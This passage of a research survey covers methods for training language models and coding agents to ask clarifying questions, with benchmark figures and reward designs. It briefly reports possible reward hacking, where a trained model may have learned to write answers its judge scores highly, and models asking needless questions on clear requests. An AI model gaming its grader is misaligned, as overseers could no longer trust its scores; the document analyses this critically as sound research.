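Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 real conversations and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user with a simpler prompt than CollabLLM's, wrote 418 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real people. It also made fewer grammatical errors, gave more personal details about the user it was playing, and gave much more positive feedback. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users were polite in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for real people. Simulated users also flattered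 the assistant more in *PRISM-X* (2026), averaging 3.41 on a ten-point scale of agreement and validation, compared with 1.18 for real people.

A simulated user who writes long, friendly answers makes a clarifying question look more useful and less annoying than it would be with a person who types five words. The token penalty accounts for the effort of reading and typing, but not for irritation or the chance that the user gives up.

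Simulated users also make assistants look better than they are. In customer-service tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that an agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM-8b on the users' side of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of maths and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Some of that drop may not be due to realism, because UserLM-8b left out more of the necessary facts and often added demands that weren't part of the task.

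### Whether the assistant learns the simulator's habits

Training on simulated users may still work even if they differ from real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. One copy was trained with a general model told to play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Two language models scored each whole conversation.

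The team then ran a study modeled on CollabLLM's writing study, in which 283 new participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-played user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user 58.1% of the time.

The judges' scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, suggest why:

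| Assistant's training | Tested with the role-played user | Tested with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| With the role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| With the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

With the role-played user, both trained assistants appear equally good. With the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with the role-played user does much worse than the other, as we would expect if it had adapted to that simulator's behaviour. But it still scores 12 points more than the untrained model, while the human participants saw no improvement, so part of the problem may be the judges that supplied the reward.

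This is strong evidence for the objection, but it doesn't overturn CollabLLM's human study. Suh and colleagues used a smaller model and a different reward, with no reference documents and no explicit penalty for tokens, and they skipped the initial training on GPT-4o's replies. Any of these differences could explain why role-play helped in one study and not in the other. The choice of simulator also seems to matter less for some tasks. On a benchmark of real requests, the fine-tuned simulator gave the largest advantage in creative writing and no significant advantage in maths or coding.

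Giving the role-played users varied personalities raised the assistant's win rate against the untrained model on the same benchmark from 55.4% to 61.3%, still short of the 68.4% achieved with the fine-tuned user. Using a larger model for the role-play made no significant difference.

### Simulators that learn from real users

Fine-tuning on real messages produces more convincing simulated users. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators picked the real person from a pair of conversations over 98% of the time when the other user was simulated by a general model, but only 49.5% of the time when it was a specially trained simulator. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators that also rate each of the assistant's replies as a user might. Assistants trained with these simulators did better than those trained with prompted ones, and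 using the ratings as the reward cut the computation by more than half, because training no longer needed a separate judge.

But a simulator that sounds like a person may not behave like one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour and ratings matched people's in customer service. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, and people compared with one another scored 92.7. The researchers think that small fine-tuned models struggle to follow the detailed instructions these tasks require.

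That weakness is a problem for training, because an assistant can't learn which questions help if the simulated user doesn't stick to its goal. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulator both for covering the user's goal and for evading a detector trained to spot simulated users. Their model, UserLM-2.0, met the standards for both in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

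## Reinforcement learning that puts a value and a cost on each question

CollabLLM has to simulate the rest of a conversation several times to test whether a question was worth asking. It takes less computation to check whether the user's reply makes a good final answer more probable. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early training method based on this idea.

Mistral 7B received everyday requests, such as what wine goes with steak, from simulated users with invented life stories. Mistral couldn't see the stories, but GPT-4 used them to write a tailored answer for each user. Mistral then held ten conversations about each request, asking up to three questions in each. A conversation's score was the probability that the original Mistral, after reading the conversation, would write GPT-4's answer. The highest-scoring conversation for each request became an example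 for supervised fine-tuning, and the process repeated with the new model.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks. The training examples had to include Mistral's own answers as well as its questions. When Andukuri and colleagues trained on the questions alone, the model lost its ability to answer and its win rate fell. When they used GPT-4's tailored answers, the model learned to mention personal details that the user hadn't revealed, and its win rate ended at about 50%.

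The trained model's better questions explain little of its 72% win rate. When the original model wrote the answers from the trained model's conversations, the win rate was only 57% after two rounds of training and 50% after three. Andukuri and colleagues think the original model hadn't learned to use what the users told it. Selecting whole conversations is also crude, because a conversation with one useful question can add two useless ones to the training data.

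### CIGAsk: a separate score for each question

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, from September 2026, introduces CIGAsk, a reinforcement learning method that scores every question separately. The score is the question's counterfactual information gain:

gain = ln P(correct answer, given the conversation) − ln P(correct answer, given the same conversation without the user's reply)

A frozen copy of the model supplies both probabilities. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiplies it by 0.3.

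One question in PACIFIC, the financial dataset that Chen and colleagues used for ACT, is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user means 2019, so the answer is 73,260. Suppose the frozen model gives that answer a probability of 0.1. The model asks which period the user means, the user says "as of December 31, 2019", and the probability rises to 0.6. The gain is ln 6, or 1.79, and the score is 0.54. If the model asks for more context instead, the user repeats the question, and the probability might rise to only 0.11, for a score of 0.03.

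GPT-4o plays the user. Its prompt includes the intended interpretation of the request but not the answer, and instructs it not to give figures. This makes it less likely to hint at the answer than the simulated user in the double-turn experiments, which had the answer.

The gain can't teach a model to ask if it never does, so CIGAsk adds a bonus at the end of the conversation, based on the dataset's ambiguity labels:

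| Request | Model asks at least once | Model answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | −0.30 | 0 |

The reward for the final answer is its F1 score, from 0 to 1. On an ambiguous request, asking earns 0.6 more reward than guessing, before the F1 score is added, however likely the guess is to be right. This departs from the rule for when a question is worth asking. There is also no penalty for a second or third question.

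Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 1,300 conversations that contain clarifying questions. Then, in up to 300 steps of GRPO, the model makes five attempts at each request and can ask up to three questions per attempt. The fine-tuned model asked no questions when tested, though it must have asked some occasionally during GRPO, where its replies are more random.

### A worked example with five attempts

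GRPO applies an attempt's adjusted score, called its advantage, to everything the model wrote in that attempt. For the text of a question, CIGAsk instead uses the sum of two advantages. The first compares the attempt's final score (F1 plus bonus) with those of the other attempts, and the second compares the question's score with those of the other questions in the group. For the rest of the text, CIGAsk uses only the first advantage.

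Suppose the five attempts at the carryforward question go like this:

| Attempt | Final score | Question score | Advantage from final score | Advantage from question score | Total at the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, answers correctly | 1.3 | 0.54 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| Asks which period, misreads the table | 0.3 | 0.54 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Asks for more context, answers wrongly | 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
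| Guesses 2018 | −0.3 | – | −1.4 | – | – |
| Guesses 2019 | 0.7 | – | +0.5 | – | – |

Ordinary GRPO would give "which period?" an advantage of −0.3 whenever the model later misread the table, the same as the vague request for context. CIGAsk makes the model more likely to ask about the period and much less likely to make the vague request.

Comparing questions with each other has some odd effects. If only one of the five attempts asks a question, that question has nothing to be compared with and gets an advantage of 0. A useful question can get a negative advantage if the others in its group were more useful. The multiplier of 0.3 also cancels out when CIGAsk divides by the standard deviation.

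### Results by dataset and model size

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, separately on PACIFIC, Abg-CoQA and AmbigNQ, the question set behind AmbigQA. All scores are out of 100, and AmbigNQ counts only exact matches:

| Model | PACIFIC, F1 | PACIFIC, F1 after asking | Asked on ambiguous | Asked on clear | Abg-CoQA, F1 | AmbigNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
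| 7B, prompted to ask or answer | 48.1 | 41.8 | 32.9% | 41.0% | 55.4 | 7.6 |
| 3B, fine-tuning only | 54.3 | – | 0% | 0% | 58.9 | 5.6 |
| 7B, fine-tuning only | 58.1 | – | 0% | 0% | 63.8 | 10.9 |
| 3B, CIGAsk | 67.3 | 63.3 | 53.9% | 17.9% | 63.5 | 27.1 |
| 7B, CIGAsk | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 72.4 | 51.1 |

CIGAsk improved every answer score, and the larger model gained more. But only 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so about 61% of the 7B model's clarifying questions were about clear requests. Its asking rates imply a macro F1 of about 69 for choosing when to ask, compared with 89.6 for ACT after training on 250 conversations.

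The paper compares CIGAsk with ACT's published scores, which come from a different model, Zephyr 7B, and a different test procedure. It also reports results for Zephyr trained with CIGAsk, which scored an F1 of 68.6 after asking, compared with 62.0 for ACT. This model asked for clarification on 71.2% of ambiguous questions and 4.4% of clear ones, for a macro F1 of about 84. CIGAsk therefore seems better at using the user's reply and ACT at deciding when to ask, but this is tentative because CIGAsk was trained on 15,087 questions and ACT on fewer than 2,000 examples.

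Removing parts of the reward shows what each one does for the 7B model on PACIFIC:

| Reward | F1 | F1 after asking | Asked on ambiguous | Asked on clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the information gain | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the ambiguity bonus | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The model asks mainly because of the labels. Rewarding correct answers and informative questions wasn't enough to make it ask about most ambiguous requests.

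The benefit of the information gain is less certain, because each figure comes from a single training run. Changing the bonus from 0.30 to 0.10 or 0.50 lowered the overall F1 to about 70, which is worse than removing the information gain. Either the method needs a carefully chosen bonus or scores vary a lot from run to run. The evidence for freezing the scoring model is stronger, because F1 after asking fell from 76.8 to 35.9 when the model in training scored its own questions.

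The score also depends on whether the simulated user answers the question correctly. With Qwen2.5-3B as the user, overall F1 fell to 67.7. In a hand check of eight ambiguous cases, that user's reply matched the intended reading only once. In one case, the model asked which period the user meant, and the simulated user replied fiscal year 2019, although the intended period was the first to second quarter. Such a reply can lower the probability of the correct answer and give a good question a low score.

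*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) detects ambiguity without human labels. Several models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. Widespread disagreement suggests that a question is needed, and the best question is the one whose answer reduces the disagreement most. But models can also disagree because they lack the relevant fact, or agree because they all make the same guess, such as that "Portland" means Portland, Oregon. CLAIM therefore has another model judge whether the request is complete, and a further model settles the cases where the two signals conflict.

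### Telling the model what a question costs

CIGAsk's penalty for a needless question is fixed during training, but the right cost depends on the situation. A driver using voice control may prefer a short question to a long answer, while someone at a desk may prefer the opposite. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* therefore puts the costs in the prompt and trains the model to respond to them. The reward is

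R = F1 − α × questions asked − β × words in the final answer

with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. One of the paper's ambiguous queries is "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could refer to the men's or the women's team. Suppose 90% of users mean the men's team and the model knows both answers. A single answer takes three words and an answer for both teams takes 13. The average rewards are:

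| α | β | Guess the men's team | Answer for both | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 87.9 | 90.9 | 95.9 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 87.9 | 90.9 | 77.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 75 | 35 | 65 |

The best choice is to ask when the penalty for questions is low, to hedge when that penalty is high but the penalty for words is low, and to guess when both are high.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, allowing it at most one question, while another copy of the model played the user. For each query and pair of costs, they found the sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering briefly, with the highest average reward across all readings of the query. They then fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence, and repeated the process twice. Averaging across readings keeps a single lucky guess from becoming a training example, but, like double-turn labelling, it gives every reading equal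 weight.

The trained model asked less on AmbigQA as the stated cost rose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same costs in a prompt, asked more:

| Model | Asked at α = 0 | Asked at α = 2 | Asked at α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

The trained model also responded sensibly to costs it hadn't seen in training, though it adjusted less accurately on individual queries. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed whether a question was the best choice, the model made the right change 45% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. For changes in β, the figures were only 9% and 14%.

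The gain in reward depended on the dataset. On PACIFIC's ambiguous questions, the trained model averaged 54.3, compared with 45.5 for the untrained model when it always asked. On PACIFIC's clear questions, it averaged 65.7, compared with 56.9 for always answering directly. On AmbigQA, it was only slightly ahead of a version of Gemma fine-tuned on direct answers, with 6.6 compared with 3.6 on ambiguous questions and 31.4 compared with 31.0 on clear ones.

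### When GRPO stops asking too soon

A model can fail to learn to ask the right number of questions even when the reward favours that number. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) shows this with conversations from a simulated clothes shop. A customer asks about "that jacket", and the model has a list of the items the customer could mean. It can ask up to three questions, each about one attribute, such as the brand or the side of the scene, and a scripted customer always answers truthfully. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question.

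Under this reward, the model should keep asking. With two jackets left, a guess gives an average reward of 0, while first asking a question that separates them gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained Qwen2.5-7B by supervised fine-tuning on the decisions of an oracle, a program that is given the right item and always asks the question that best narrows the list. They then trained the fine-tuned model with GRPO in five separate runs, each with a different random seed. In one run, after about 8,000 training conversations, the model stopped asking a second question. By the end of that run, it answered after one question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or three.

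GRPO's way of assigning credit may explain this. Suppose two questions are needed. An attempt that asks both scores 0.8, but one that asks once and guesses right scores 0.9. A wrong guess scores −1.1, so guessing is worse on average, but a lucky guess can still score highest in a group of only four attempts. Once all four attempts stop after one question, their scores differ only by luck. Fewer than 10% of the training conversations needed more than one question, so the model had few chances to relearn to ask a second question.

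The researchers' own method, BACE, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged. At each turn, that model writes a possible question and a possible answer, and a separately trained chooser picks between them. The chooser also sees which items the customer's replies haven't ruled out. The table compares BACE with GRPO and ArCHer, another reinforcement learning method. The last three columns give the share of conversations in which the model chose the right item after exactly as many questions as the oracle:

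| Method | Average reward | One question needed | Two needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.938 | 97.6% | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 99.0% | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 98.3% | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 97.8% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

BACE avoided GRPO's failure but barely improved on supervised training. Its advantage in the last column is four conversations out of 48. BACE's chooser can be trained from the final result alone, without the oracle's decision at every turn that supervised training needs. However, BACE still relies on a model trained on the oracle's decisions.

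More than 99% of the chooser's decisions followed a simple rule, "ask while more than one item is left". Since ordinary code keeps track of the remaining items, a programmer could have written that rule by hand. BACE helped more when the fine-tuned model had been trained only on real conversations, without the synthetic ones that added more examples with multiple questions. In that case, BACE raised the average reward from 0.908 to 0.945.

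Deciding whether to ask a first question is unusually easy in this experiment, because an unambiguous request comes with a list of just one item. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B without training or instructions asked a question in 52% of the conversations that needed none, and failed to ask one in 74% of the conversations that needed it. Most of its questions were offers, such as to add an item to the cart.

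### Checklists and false premises

CIGAsk values a question by its effect on the answer. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, instead use a checklist of missing facts. A language model creates the checklist by removing details from a complete problem and listing them. In one medical question, "a 65-year-old man with a history of diabetes and hypertension" becomes "a patient", and his age and medical history go on the checklist.

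A judge model, Qwen3-30B, reads each turn and gives a reward:

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the checklist | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of it | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

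GRPO training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions with missing facts from 33.2% to 61.5% on AskBench, the researchers' benchmark. The share of answers given only after the model had collected every missing fact rose from 21.4% to 67.9%.

Collecting every fact isn't always necessary, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of the problems correctly but had all the missing facts in only 12.4% of cases. Some of the problems are multiple-choice, which makes guessing easier. An early answer still receives a reward of −2.0, even if it is correct.

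It also doesn't cover requests that are already complete. On another benchmark, the untrained model answered every clear request directly, but the trained one did so only 62.5% of the time. Judging from the published percentages, this test may have had as few as eight clear requests, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

AskBench also has requests that contain all the facts but include a confident false claim, which the model has to correct before it answers. One physics problem, for example, includes the false claim that the length of a particle's path doesn't affect its chance of survival. After training on such requests, Qwen corrected every false claim before answering in 89.4% of cases, up from 18.8%. Its accuracy rose less, from 44.3% to 54.8%, and it asked at least one unnecessary question in 46.3% of conversations. The version trained on requests with missing facts was more accurate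 on these false-claim requests, at 62.8%, and asked unnecessary questions in 21.0% of them. The penalty for answering early is a likely cause of the extra questions, since Zhao and colleagues use the same reward values for both tasks.

Some of the other results are hard to believe. The model trained on false claims also improved from 30.9% to 78.1% on the original, complete questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 99.2% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Learning to question a user shouldn't teach a 7-billion-parameter model that much science. The same judge model provides both the training reward and the AskBench scores, so the trained model may have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the judge's verdicts on final answers held up in checks with other judges.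 Test questions could also have leaked into the training data.

### How current models handle vague open-ended requests

Most of these experiments use questions with short, checkable answers. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, from November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested open-ended requests instead. They took 250 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. In their example, a user asks for help summarising an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. One vaguer version keeps the details but replaces "summarize" with "work on". The other is just "Help me work on this article".

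Every untrained model they tested asked about fewer than 11% of the vague requests. The table shows how often four of them asked, and how the rate changed for Qwen3.5-27B with a prompt or training:

| Model | Task unclear | Task unclear and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | – |
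| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The low rates in the first column aren't necessarily a fault. Someone who mentions an article and five bullet points almost certainly wants a summary, and a good assistant could just write one. The second column is better evidence that models guess too much, because the user's goal is no longer stated in the request.

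Prompting made Qwen ask questions much more often, but it asked about complete requests as often as vague ones. DialogGRPO, a training method, did much better. It maps out many possible conversations in advance, using a stronger model to propose questions at each point. It scores each question on how many missing facts it reveals immediately and on the average quality of the final answers it can lead to, minus a penalty for each further turn. Training then favours the questions that score above the others at the same point, without simulating a user again. Supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring conversations produced most of the improvement.

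Vague requests may be easier to tell from complete ones here than in real use. A language model made all the vague versions by removing the same kinds of words, and the vaguest usually keep only a short phrase naming the topic, so the trained models may have learned to recognise the editing. The models chose almost at random which AmbigQA queries to ask about, which would fit this explanation because AmbigQA's ambiguities occur naturally. The simulated user is also ideal, since it reveals a missing fact whenever a question matches it, and Zhang and colleagues describe their gains as a likely upper bound.

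## Coding agents given incomplete tasks

A coding agent is a language model that can search a project's files, edit them and run programs. A chatbot that guesses wrong gives the user a bad answer, but an agent may build hours of work on a wrong guess.

*The model won't question your premise* (Leth, 2026) describes a case of this. Leth was using the agent Claude Code on an app that works out which food is causing someone's symptoms. He tested the app on invented diaries in which one food made an imaginary person ill. The agent had set that food to cause illness about half the times the person ate it, a figure Leth never chose or wrote down. He tuned the app through several rounds of tests before trying the milder reactions his real users would have, and the earlier results no longer held.

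The rule for when a question is worth asking gave a wrong guess a value of 0. For an agent the value can be negative, because someone has to find and undo the work. Call that extra loss D, on a scale where a finished task is worth 1. If the guess is right with probability p, asking is better when

c < (1 − p) × (1 + D)

When p is 0.6, the limit on c is 0.4 if D is 0 and 1.2 if D is 2. But c can also be larger for an agent. Someone typing to a chatbot is usually there to answer a question, whereas someone who starts an agent and goes to lunch may come back to find that it stopped after two minutes to ask one.

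An agent can also search for the missing fact. If searching takes effort s and succeeds with probability f, and asking takes effort c, then searching first and asking only if the search fails takes s + (1 − f) × c on average. This is less than asking at once when s is less than f × c. A search will nearly always find the file that contains a function, but it may not reveal what the user wants the function to do. The Code task in the sharded benchmark involved none of these choices, since the user volunteered every fact and the model had no project to search.

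### Removing detail from real issues

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), earlier titled *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, tested agents on software tasks with missing details. The study started from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 Python projects. Human annotators had judged each issue complete enough to solve. The agent has to change the project's code, and the project's tests show whether the change works.

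GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a summary that kept the technical terms but lost most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. The experiment compares three conditions:

| Condition | What the agent receives | Can it ask the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original issue | No |
| Hidden | The summary | No |
| Interaction | The summary | Yes, and its instructions require it to |

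GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had the original issue and a list of the files that needed changing, and it replied "I don't have that information" to questions about anything else.

All six models solved significantly more issues in Interaction than in Hidden (up to 74% more in relative terms), but significantly fewer than in Full. In Interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

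Those percentages include issues that an agent can solve without asking anything, so they are higher than the share of lost success that the agents recovered. Suppose an agent solves 50 issues in Full, 25 in Hidden and 40 in Interaction. It has reached 80% of its Full score but recovered only 15 of the 25 issues it lost, or 60%. The figure for Sonnet 4 is especially uncertain because the paper's text gives the model's Interaction success as about 42%, while one of the tables implies about 62%.

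The Hidden scores may also be higher than they would be on a company's private code. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps correctly from prior knowledge, which is easier when the projects are public and may have been in its training data. Sonnet 4 made up for missing detail by exploring the code at length and trying several solutions. This cost so much that the team ran only 100 of the 500 issues in that condition.

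Asking questions didn't reduce the number of steps the agents took per issue. Sonnet 4 averaged 65 in the Hidden setting and 75 in the Interaction setting, and Qwen 3 Coder averaged about 65 in both.

### Noticing that something is missing

The agents asked in that experiment because they had to. Without such an instruction, they almost never did. To find out whether they could tell when a question was needed, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them either the full issue or the summary at random, with one of three prompts. Each cell shows how often the agent asked about summaries, then how often it asked about full issues:

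| Model | "You can ask if anything is unclear" | "Check that you have everything first" | "Asking is critical to success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
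| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The column headings paraphrase the prompts. Only the two Sonnet models did well with any of the prompts, and each did best with a different one. Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek ask less.

The missing information should have been easy to notice, because the summaries are short and contain little code. Real incomplete issues tend to include more snippets, error messages and links. An agent that misses the gap in a short summary will probably also miss it in a detailed report that lacks one important fact, so Sonnet 4's 82% may overstate how well it would do on real issues. On the other hand, the team counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code for longer before asking would be counted as missing the gap. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer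 agents may do better.

### Looking in the code before asking

The Sonnet models usually read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, averaging about four questions per issue. DeepSeek and Qwen asked before reading the code, averaging 4.6 and 6.0 questions, some about details that were in the code. To estimate how much information an agent gained, the team measured how far the user's answers shifted a numerical representation of the task's meaning. Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 and Qwen 0.179, so Sonnet 4 gained nearly as much information with a third fewer questions. Llama averaged only 2.6 questions and gained the least information, because many of its questions were as vague as "Are there any existing workarounds?"

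The value of asking which files to change depends on how well the agent can search for them itself. Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of issues when it had asked the user for this information and 37.9% when it hadn't. For Sonnet 4, which is better at navigating code, the figures were 67.2% and 60.8%. The agents chose when to ask, so the issues in the two groups may differ in difficulty, but the smaller gap for Sonnet 4 is consistent with it being able to find most of the files itself. Qwen solved slightly fewer issues after asking, at 52.4% against 55.4%. In the logs, it searched for the files even after the user had told it where they were.

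### Which missing facts matter

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), by two members of the same team and a new co-author, examines which facts an agent most needs. The researchers read annotators' notes on 112 badly incomplete issues and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then labelled the categories present in each of the 500 SWE-Bench Verified issues and wrote three versions of every issue, each leaving out different categories.

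An agent running Seed OSS 36B, an open model from ByteDance, attempted 700 of these versions without asking any questions. Its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% on the complete issues.

To divide the loss among the categories, the researchers trained a model to predict success from the categories present, then calculated each category's Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that category is added, across every possible order of adding the categories. Suppose the predicted success rate is 24% with neither error information nor expected behaviour, 36% with error information alone, 28% with expected behaviour alone and 44% with both. Error information adds 12 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 14 points. Expected behaviour adds 4 or 8, so its value is 6. Together, the two values equal the 20-point difference between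 having neither category and having both.

The researchers averaged the sizes of these values over the 700 attempts and scaled them to add up to 1:

| Category | Example of a missing fact | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change, and how | 0.184 |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 0.163 |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 0.143 |
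| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 0.105 |
| External references | The contents of a linked page | 0.065 |

Error messages plausibly matter most because they often show the file or line where the program failed. But the margins of error overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend rather than a firm ranking.

The paper also concludes that the facts people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most. This conclusion depends on numbers that the paper reports inconsistently. Its table shows error information missing from 65% of the 112 issues and expected behaviour missing from 33%, but its text swaps the two percentages. If the table is right, error information is both the most valuable category and the one most often missing.

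### Which questions a user can answer

Asking about a valuable fact doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano wrote questions about the 500 incomplete issues, and GPT-5 sorted the questions into three groups. A question was answerable if the original issue contained the answer and the shortened version didn't. It was redundant if the shortened version already contained the answer, and unanswerable if neither version did.

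Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or run. "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) is easier to answer than "What is the middleware execution order?", which is about the inside of the program, and "Which Python version?" is easier than "What is the optimal version?" As lists of questions grew longer, the share of answerable ones fell and success levelled off.

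The original issue is only a rough guide to what a user knows. Most developers could run a test and paste the output if an agent asked, but the question counts as unanswerable if the original issue doesn't include that output. A question about an error message counts as answerable if the issue includes the message, even though a real user may no longer have it.

### The four-stage reward

The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a version of Qwen3 8B that reads an issue and writes all its questions before a separate agent starts work. The most direct reward, whether the agent then solves the issue, would require running the agent for up to 30 steps for every set of questions in training. CIGAsk avoids similar computation by measuring how the user's reply changes the probability of a known short answer, but a software task has no such answer.

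Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples from other software projects. The fine-tuned model often asked about facts already in the issue, or used stock questions that would fit almost any bug report. GRPO training on 1,000 more issues then rewarded each set of questions on four scores:

1. Non-redundancy = 1 − redundant questions / all questions
2. Diversity = 1 − similar questions / all questions, where "similar" covers repeats within the set and stock questions that also appear for other issues
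3. Answerability = answerable questions / all questions
4. Task relevance = the average weight of the categories that the questions ask about

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + task relevance)

The scoring runs in that order, and a set that scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity gets a reward of 0. Without the early check on redundancy, the model could score well on answerability by asking for facts the user had already given, because the original issue also contains them.

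One test issue concerns unwanted spaces in PDFs made with Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. The paper labels each model's questions, which gives three of the four scores (diversity also depends on the questions asked about other issues):

| Model | Non-redundancy | Answerability | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 3/4 | 2/4 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 4/4 | 3/4 | 0.16 |
| CLARITI | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0.22 |

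CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked for similar things, but also asked whether the spaces were written into an intermediate file or added by the typesetting software, a question few users could answer.

### Fewer questions for the same success

The team compared CLARITI with the two GPT-5 models on 250 incomplete issues, using the same agent throughout:

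| Who asks | Issues solved | Lost success recovered | Questions per issue | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 38% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 69% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 75% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, with the full issue | 41.6% | 100% | – | – |

*Asking What Matters* reports that CLARITI, given incomplete issues, reached 88% of the score achieved with full issues and recovered 75% of the success lost to the missing information. It resolved only three more of the 250 issues than GPT-5, so the two are effectively tied on success, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It used 26% of its questions to ask about error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5. CLARITI asked three questions per issue, and only about one of them was answerable.

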